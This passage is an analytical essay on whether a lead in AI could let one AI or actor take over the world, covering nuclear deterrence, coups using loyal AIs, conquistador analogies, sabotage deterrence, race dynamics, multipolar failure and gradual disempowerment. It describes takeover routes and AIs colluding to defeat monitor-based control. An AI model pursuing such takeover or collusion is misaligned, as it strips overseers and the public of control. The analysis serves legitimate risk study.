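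To escape this, the leader would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all its opponent's nuclear forces. If the opponent has 200 hidden weapons and the leader has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a 99.995 per cent chance for each weapon. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so even a superintelligence might not know its real odds. The opponent can also use decoys, move its weapons at random, or find ways to deliver them that a missile shield wouldn't stop.

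The chances might not be independent, because the leader could stop many weapons at once by disabling the opponent's command system. Fearon therefore wants states to isolate these systems from outside networks much more rigorously. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who run them, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case.

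Fearon mainly discusses states, which don't want to lose their cities. An AI acting for itself might not care about cities, but it would care about the chips and power stations it runs on. A threat to destroy those might deter it, at least until it had built spares somewhere safe.

The military route is also slow. A brilliant design for a swarm of drones is useless without factories, supplies, and people or robots trained to operate the drones. Unless the leader already has a highly automated arms industry, putting these in place will probably take years, which its opponents can use to build defences. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AI might make similar gains possible against opponents without nuclear weapons.

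Cyberattacks need little more than computers and a way into the target's systems, and they can take effect within hours. But the damage is often temporary. Fearon argues that an attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government to disarm a nuclear power permanently. Defenders can fix weaknesses, keep backup communications and use AI to look for intruders. If both sides can break into each other's systems, neither can be sure its own weapons will work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

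An attacker's advantage in this area may also be short-lived. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model had completed its 32-step simulated attack on a network for the first time. In May it reported that a second developer's model had done the same. So among the models it tested, the first developer's lead lasted only about a month. A simulated attack is much easier than disabling a great power's armed forces, and with a lead that short, even a developer that could do that would have had only a few weeks to make the results permanent.

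Economic growth would take longer. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of the world's output starts growing by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would take 14 years to reach 90 per cent of world output, or five if its economy doubled every year. The country would also need enormous numbers of chips, power stations, factories and robots, so other countries would see what was happening and could copy its methods or refuse to sell it materials. And if Fearon is right about North Korea, even a country whose economy dwarfed all the others couldn't safely overthrow a nuclear-armed government.

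A company that tried to turn a lead in AI into control of the world would have to deal with its own government first. One commenter on Grace's post imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds an AI to beat the markets. In this scenario, other traders notice the fund's success immediately, and investigators arrive before the AI has learned anything about running a country.

Political influence needs the fewest physical inputs, since an AI could advise leaders or run propaganda with hardly any equipment of its own. Winning people's trust might take years, though a coup by someone who already had access to a country's security systems might take days. Fearon expects AI to help small groups spread distrust, but people who trust nobody won't necessarily obey the AI.

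He also cites a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on the risk that a head of state, an officer or the head of an AI project could use AIs loyal to one person to seize power. Possible defences include checking AIs for hidden loyalties, dividing control of them between institutions, and relying on people for some essential military jobs. A successful coup would give the plotters a great power's army and nuclear weapons without their having to defeat them. But they would still face the other nuclear powers, whose weapons would still work.

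The best plan for taking control might combine several routes, such as using cyberattacks to support a coup and then economic growth to build an unbeatable army. Each step would give the leader more power but also alarm other countries more. A government that saw its companies falling behind could pay for their research or force the leader to share. Leopold Aschenbrenner's influential 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, as summarized by pimpale, predicts that the US government will partly nationalize AI development and combine the laboratories' research. A company's lead would then become part of a country's lead, and the company might have little say over its use.

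### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquest of the Americas is a favourite example of how a small group with better technology can defeat an empire. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, notes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Within about two years he had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the Inca emperor and took him hostage. Both forces had steel armour and guns, but their soldiers were still easy enough to kill and their ammunition was limited.

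Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the Spanish conquests. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro, for instance, could learn from what Cortés had done. So an AI might be able to take over the world without astonishing new weapons if it was somewhat better than its opponents at making plans and finding allies.

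Cortés's allies did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, so the Spaniards were about 1 per cent of the force. The American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas* calls it "far too simple" to argue that the Spaniards conquered the native population, because they had thousands of allies, the most loyal of whom were the Tlaxcalans.

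Many of the best-known accounts of the conquest also come from the Spaniards. Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* reports that researchers are re-examining them alongside Indigenous sources, and quotes the archaeologist David Carballo, who calls the traditional version "Spanish men aggrandizing their own story". In the newer version, the Spaniards depended heavily on the Tlaxcalans and Texcocans, who had their own aims.

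But the importance of allies only partly undermines the comparison, because an AI could have allies too. In a comment under Grace's post, Kokotajlo imagined a war between groups of humans in which an AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. The Spaniards also ended up in charge, after breaking their treaties with the people who had helped them.

Disease is harder to dismiss. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Making Historical Arguments* concludes that European viruses were at least as significant as military technology. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Tenochtitlán, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed people on every side in Mexico. He limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption after other readers stressed the importance of smallpox, but withdrew this caveat after reading three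 long histories. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he had described one history he was reading as a work from the 1830s, so at least some of his reading predated the recent research.

His best reply to the argument about disease is the example of the third conqueror in his title, Afonso de Albuquerque. Between 1506 and 1513, Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, with about a thousand soldiers at a time and no help from plague or civil war. His opponents had gunpowder too, and sometimes more cannons than he did. But Albuquerque's aim was much more modest than conquering an empire, and he didn't fully achieve it. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed, which left the Red Sea trade route open to his rivals.

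All three conquerors had a safe home base, which an AI company would lack. The Aztecs and Incas couldn't attack Spain, and Albuquerque's opponents weren't going to attack Lisbon, so the conquerors could lose an entire expedition and try again. A company that tried to take over the world would have its offices and data centres within reach of the governments it was attacking, at least one of which would have jurisdiction over them.

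The conquests also don't show that one agent will win. The Spaniards fought each other even while conquering Mexico and Peru, and Spain's European rivals later took colonies of their own. Kokotajlo thinks AIs could likewise conquer the world while competing fiercely among themselves. This would be a disaster for people, but the result could still be multipolar. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes the timing problem these AIs would face. A group of AIs that attacks too early may lose to humans, but if it waits too long, another group may seize the most valuable resources first.

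### Why the nuclear monopoly did not produce domination

People who doubt that a lead would bring control often mention the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom attributes the United States' decision not to use it to take over the world mostly to human reluctance, but the country may also have been unable to.

The United States had at most a few dozen bombs as late as 1947, and aircraft would have had to carry each one past Soviet defences. The Soviet army could have responded by invading western Europe. One commenter told Grace that domination would have been very hard to keep. Even if the Soviet Union had surrendered, the United States would have had to inspect or occupy the largest country in the world indefinitely to make sure it never built a bomb.

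Reluctance also mattered. According to pimpale, senior officers advocated a preventive war, and President Eisenhower objected that there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". But Eisenhower took office in 1953, more than three years after the first Soviet test, so his remark doesn't explain what happened during the monopoly.

An AI that controlled the same bombs might have been more willing to attack, but it would have had just as few of them. Perhaps it could have gained more from its lead in other ways, such as catching the spies in the Manhattan Project or sabotaging Soviet reactors. We can't learn from this example how an agent able to dominate the world would behave, since the United States was probably both unwilling and unable to do so.

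The US nuclear monopoly shows how long it can take to turn an invention into power. The United States had the world's largest economy and a four-year lead, and still didn't build enough bombs in time to be sure of winning a war. Current leads in AI are weeks or months. An AI that greatly accelerated manufacturing could do more with a short lead, but it would first have to build the factories.

Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world, it would have been hard for any small group within it to do so. The scientists at Los Alamos built the first bombs but had almost no control over their use. The employees of an AI company might be in a similar position if their government took an interest.

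### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who see that someone is close to a decisive advantage can try to stop them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

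The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) alludes to mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas a state that relies on MAIM threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. If every major power expects this to happen, none has much to gain from trying to get far ahead.

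Deterrence works only if rivals can tell that a project is getting dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this would be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing a better AI. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, there may be nothing new to see. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption, that there is some level of progress which other states can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

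The sabotage also has to be reliable enough to deter a rival. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time, and a 70 per cent chance of stopping it once noticed. The project then has a 51 per cent chance of surviving, and a leader who expects to gain control of the world might accept those odds. Destroying a data centre might also only delay the project if a copy of the trained model survived somewhere else. Peter Wildeford argues against the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

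A state can also make its projects harder to sabotage. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, describes three ways to avert an attack: protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the other side. Threats of retaliation are less useful if nobody can tell who carried out a cyberattack. Building a data centre deep under a mountain makes it safer from unprovoked attack, but it also lets its owners ignore MAIM, so their rivals may decide to attack before it is finished.

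In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states would probably threaten to sabotage each other's projects anyway, and that stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. They may be right that the temptation will exist, but states might also give in to it by mistake, or use the threat of an imaginary superintelligence as an excuse for war. In the same collection as Mueller's chapter, Miles Brundage suggests linking threats to clear safety standards, so that a country would know in advance how to avoid an attack.

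If Fearon is right, there is much less reason for sabotage, because a rival that can't overcome nuclear deterrence isn't worth starting a war over. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear weapons are about to become useless has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

Whether sabotage favours one dominant AI or many depends largely on who it hurts. If it mostly slows the leader, it helps keep power spread among several rivals. But the leader could also use its better AI to sabotage everyone else first, which might increase its lead.

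### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Some people conclude from the possibility of a decisive advantage that the United States should race to get it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind this advice also make it dangerous. Its supporters assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this.

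If so, a rival that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals could fail to understand what is at stake, but the argument for racing assumes they do. The project could be secret, but it is probably too big to hide. Or the rivals could think they still have a good chance of winning, but then the race must be close, and the United States might lose.

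Even the winner of the race might regret winning. An AI that can defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its owners' army if they lost control of it. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give its owners a decisive advantage before others caught up, and it would be hardest to control while improving that fast. If the owners did keep control, they would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

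Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. The numbers in this table illustrate how good each outcome might be for one state.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 8 | 3 |

The state does best if both sides hold back, but if its rival races, it should race too. With these numbers, it should hold back if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will. If racing alone were worth more than 10 instead of 8, the state would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better whatever its rival did. People disagree about racing because they value racing alone differently. Someone who thinks that the winner could control the AI and avoid a war would value it at well above 10.

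If the dilemma is one of trust, states need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, think military and civilian AI are often too similar to tell apart without inspections that would expose both commercial and military secrets. AI companies currently use much the same models for research as they sell to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view.

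Mateusz adds that a race could be a mistake even if no decisive advantage is possible. The United States and China might spend years seeking one and end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and neither side in control. He separates the claim that an AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the cost. He then asks whether, even if both claims are true, racing would still be the United States' best option once other countries had reacted.

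## Whether to study the single-AI case even if it is not the likeliest

A single winner is less likely because a lead is hard to turn into control, but people often have good reasons to study unlikely outcomes. Dam builders plan for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood because it would destroy the dam and they know how to prepare for it. Whether the single-AI case deserves similar attention depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, and what studying it can achieve.

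### Why researchers start with one AI

One AI is much easier to think about than many. A researcher can ask what it wants, what it can do and who could stop it. With ten AIs, there are 45 pairs that might trade or fight, and 1,013 possible alliances of two or more. What each AI does depends on what it expects the others to do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that the vast majority of AI safety research has been about a single system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues think this is partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare, and partly because nobody had solved even the simpler problem of a single system.

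That is a good reason to start with one AI, but conclusions about one AI may not hold for several. Someone who owns the only car on an island can safely drive on either side of the road, but this is no longer safe when there are other cars.

Another reason to study the single-AI case is that a mistake there may be permanent. If power is spread among many AIs and one turns out badly, the others may be able to contain it, and its developers can do better next time. If the bad AI already rules the world, its developers can't try again, so any work on the problem has to be done beforehand. That makes the work harder, because researchers may not know what kind of AI they are preparing for. Almost nobody in 2015 expected AI to look like GPT-4, and researchers who had to make it safe without having seen a language model would probably have failed.

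The most common reason for studying the single-AI case is that people need to know how to align an AI, meaning how to get it to do what they want, however many AIs there are. In an online discussion of this question, Christiano said he did not consider a single superintelligence likely, but he didn't think this had "much effect on the importance of AI alignment research". He expected many superintelligent systems, whose owners would still want them to do as they were told. The main difference he saw was that in such a world a safe AI has to be nearly as competitive as an unsafe one, or the people who use it will lose out.

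The person Christiano was arguing with replied that if no AI can quickly take over, developers can build lots of prototypes and discard the bad ones, so much of the research on all-powerful AIs would be of little use. This doesn't really contradict Christiano, because his remark defends studying a single AI system, not a single ruler. Research on how to make a model honest is useful even if five companies have equally good models, whereas research on which goals to give an AI that will govern the galaxy forever is useful mainly if there will be such an AI.

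### How a 20 per cent chance can deserve more effort

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one AI wins and an 80 per cent chance that power stays spread among many, and a research team must choose one case to study for a year. If it prepares for a single AI and there is one, its work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. If it prepares for many and there are many, its work lowers the chance by only half a percentage point, perhaps because the danger has many causes and the team can address only one.

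The expected benefit is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points for work on one AI and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points for work on many. The team should therefore work on the less likely case. I made up these numbers to show the method, so I change them one at a time in the table.

| Change to the example | Benefit of work on one AI | Benefit of work on many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The chance of a single winner is only 5 per cent | 0.2 | 0.475 |
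| Work on one AI lowers the risk by only 1 point | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The world could recover from half of the catastrophes that many AIs might cause, and only permanent ones count | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A quarter of the benefit of work on one AI carries over to a world of many | 1.6 | 0.4 |

In this example, a world with many AIs is four times as likely as a world with one, so work on the single-AI case has to be more than four times as effective to be the better choice, unless some of it also helps if there are many. The last row illustrates Christiano's argument with numbers.

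Some people who take the single-AI case seriously doubt that anyone can do much about it. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that goes from slightly above human level to godlike powers overnight. He thinks people would almost certainly lose control of it, because they couldn't fix the problems that appeared at each level before the AI reached the next. If he is right, preparing for such an AI might achieve very little.

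It also matters how many people already work on each problem. The single-AI case could deserve most of the effort and still be getting too much. Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers on a problem brings as much benefit as the last. With the original figures, the best way to divide 1,000 researchers is to have about 667 work on one AI and 333 on many. If 900 already work on one AI and 100 on many, the next person to join would do 4.5 times as much good by working on many.

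### Competition with no single culprit

Many AIs could cause a catastrophe without any of them trying to take over. The AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories about this in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one, companies put AIs in charge. At first each board meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. Every board wishes that all companies would keep the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors. The companies trade more and more with each other and less with people. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

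Critch calls the underlying pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, which is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". If one company drops out, a competitor takes its place and little changes. Wars and economies are his most obvious examples. Someone who studied each AI separately, looking for one that wanted to harm people, might not find one.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano said that these AIs sounded misaligned in the ordinary way. Alignment research is supposed to prevent an AI from keeping its board happy day to day while moving further from what the board really wants. An aligned AI would explain to the board where things were heading.

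Christiano also doubted that companies would have to give up human values to survive. Suppose that people reinvest 99 per cent of what they earn on average, and one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. By his estimate, the owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the share would fall by only about a third.

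Shulman pointed out that a few governments control much of the world's wealth and most of its military power. If their AIs were honest enough to warn them that everybody was about to die, the governments could regulate the AI companies and make a deal with each other. He thought reasonably well-aligned AIs would remove most of the risk.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that nearly perfect alignment isn't good enough if the errors build up. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He also thought each step away from human control might be too small to make governments hold emergency talks. He put the chance that such a race between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent.

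They seem to disagree partly about how hard it is to check an AI. If a small team could do the check in a couple of days, and the boards skip it to save time, competition is mostly to blame. If checking the AI would take as much work as training it did, the main problem is that nobody knows how to align it. Christiano and Shulman have the better argument if alignment works well, but that is a big assumption, and competition is one reason alignment might not work well.

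### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if AI improved slowly and no AI sought power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. About 60 per cent of the US economy goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government needs taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to shoot.

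If AIs replace workers and soldiers, and AI companies pay most of the taxes, governments will have much less reason to care what people want. Something similar already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments don't need to tax their citizens, so they can ignore what those citizens want.

A solution to one problem can make another worse. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People no longer need jobs, but they depend entirely on a state that doesn't depend on them. The companies can also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

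People may not mind at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people start out receiving all income, and their income then grows by 3 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 20 per cent. After thirty years, their income is 2.4 times what it was, but only about 1 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually be unable to afford land or energy, because AIs could pay more.

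*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that this kind of decline has no single agent or defining event behind it. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen as AI spreads through society, for instance by making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

Someone who puts the single-AI case first can reply that a sudden takeover may come sooner than gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But if AI keeps improving, it may be able to seize power long before people have lost their jobs, votes and savings. People with trustworthy AI advisers would also have plenty of warning of a slow decline.

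Kulveit and colleagues think the decline in human influence could happen even if every AI followed its instructions, because competitors would replace anyone who refused to go along with it. Warnings from honest advisers would help only while people still had enough power to act on them.

### When AIs fail to cooperate, or cooperate too well

Hammond and colleagues study how AIs might interact. AIs with the same goal may fail to coordinate, those with different goals may fight, and those meant to compete may collude.

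Hammond and colleagues used two copies of GPT-3.5 to demonstrate a failure to coordinate when making way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy to move right, as drivers do in the United States, and the other to move left, as drivers do in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only two. Each copy was following a sensible rule, so testing them separately wouldn't have revealed the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect better AIs to have fewer of these accidents, because AIs with the same goal can usually tell each other what they are going to do.

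They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as AIs become more capable. In one experiment they describe, language models had to share resources such as the fish in a lake, and even the best models avoided using up the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. In another, models ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested showed some tendency to escalate conflicts, even when they had peaceful alternatives. These models are old, and later ones may do better.

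Their example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. The algorithms raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Collusion could be far more serious if it affected safety, since many plans for controlling a powerful AI use another AI to watch it, and these plans fail if the two AIs work together.

Shulman replies to this sort of concern that smart, well-aligned AIs could work out how to cooperate by themselves, so people should concentrate on aligning them. One commenter on Critch's post worried about what might happen before AIs were that smart. In his example, governments let AIs make military decisions, and the AIs commit to automatic retaliation because they sincerely believe it's the best strategy. They turn out to be bad at bargaining, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to stop. Shulman thought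 that such powerful AIs could foresee the danger and would tell their leaders. The commenter was less sure that leaders would know which AIs to trust, since an AI that is brilliant at everything else might seem brilliant at this too.

I think Shulman's reply is fairly convincing for the long run, but much less so for the first few years. Collusion should also worry people who are concerned only about a single ruler. If enough AIs secretly cooperate, they may become one agent, and nobody would predict this by studying one AI at a time.

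### Whether one ruler would be better than many

Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems such as arms races, which are expensive even if they never lead to war, and a wasteful race to colonize space. Evolution is another such problem, because over many generations competition might favour beings that put everything into growth and nothing into what makes life worth living. A singleton could change which beings do well, perhaps by limiting how fast they can copy themselves.

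Christiano is less worried about evolution. He thinks it mostly favours beings that are patient and want resources, and a patient being can gather resources now and spend them on something worthwhile later. But beings that will do anything to get resources might do better still and leave little for the others.

Bostrom sees the main danger of a singleton as everything depending on it, with no neighbours to help if it goes bad. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies to protect against its own mistakes. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be very dangerous if other powers were strong enough to resist.

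Supporters of a world of many AIs hope the AIs will keep each other in check. Suppose any AI with power has a 30 per cent chance of turning out badly. With a singleton, the chance of losing everything is then 30 per cent. If ten AIs each rule a tenth of the world and their outcomes are independent, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing everything is about 1 in 170,000.

But if any bad AI can destroy the whole world, for example with a biological weapon, the chance of losing everything is 97 per cent, because all ten AIs have to turn out well. Having many AIs is therefore safer only if the others can defend themselves against a bad one. Having many AIs also helps much less if they tend to fail together. Ten AIs that learned from similar data in similar ways could easily share the same flaw.

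Second chances have the same weakness. Developers can learn from an AI that goes wrong only if the damage is small enough to survive.

### What the assumption does to a race

People who expect a single winner tend to think that being first is extremely important. Alexander notes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity today. He thinks nuclear weapons were different, because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse. Unless there is a sudden takeoff, he thinks AI is more like the bombers, and a country two years behind would have "slightly worse AIs".

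That seems too relaxed. If effective compute keeps growing at least 12-fold a year, a two-year lead gives the leader more than 140 times as much as its rival, so rapid growth can make a lead dangerous without any sudden jump. But he is right that a lead of a few months matters much less if the leader can't use it to shut everyone else out.

Suppose a company can release its AI now, with a 60 per cent chance of being first and, if it is first, a 20 per cent chance of losing control of the AI. Or it can spend three months on safety, which halves both chances. The company values winning and keeping control at 100, and winning but losing control at 0. If the winner takes everything, releasing now is worth 48 (0.6 × 0.8 × 100) and waiting is worth 27 (0.3 × 0.9 × 100), before counting the value of a rival's victory. Waiting makes a rival's victory 30 percentage points more likely, so the company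 should wait only if it values that victory at more than 70.

If power stays spread out, the company might lose 5 per cent of its business by waiting the same three months. Releasing now is then worth 80 and waiting is worth 85.5, so the company should wait, whatever it thinks of its rivals.

Even if the winner takes everything, Alexander doubts that it matters much which of the current contenders wins. He thinks the winner would be so rich that anyone who wasn't a sadist could let everybody else live as they liked. But someone who expects a rival to set up a permanent dictatorship would value the rival's victory at close to zero, and would probably hurry to win first.

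*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In a US National Project, the government races for control of AI development worldwide. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back each other's AI development. Under Off Switch and Halt, they agree on a way to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it.

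| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgment of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a halt, and others would fill in the table differently. The two researchers see a high risk of losing control both when one country races to dominate and when many companies compete. Their preferred option would need rules that no country could evade, so it might come close to a singleton, though one run by people.

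Governments that expect many AIs would have different work to do. Hammond and colleagues want developers to test AIs in groups, which might require rival companies to work together. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much of the economy AIs control and how many important business decisions they make.

Belief in a single winner could help cause a race. If one government thinks that being first is decisive, it will hurry, and another may see this and hurry too, even if neither has learned anything new about AI. The belief could also help create a single winner, if a government responds by merging its companies into one project with a bigger lead than any of them had before. But if the competitors stay separate and closely matched, the race makes a single winner less likely, and the belief could cause a lot of dangerous haste and still turn out to be false.

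It is hard to say how much the belief matters, because companies would compete for customers anyway. It probably affects the risks they are willing to take more than whether they compete. Alexander says that everyone he knows who believes in a fast takeoff also expects it to end in disaster. A government that expects only the takeoff has a reason to race, but if it also expected the disaster, it would have a strong reason not to.
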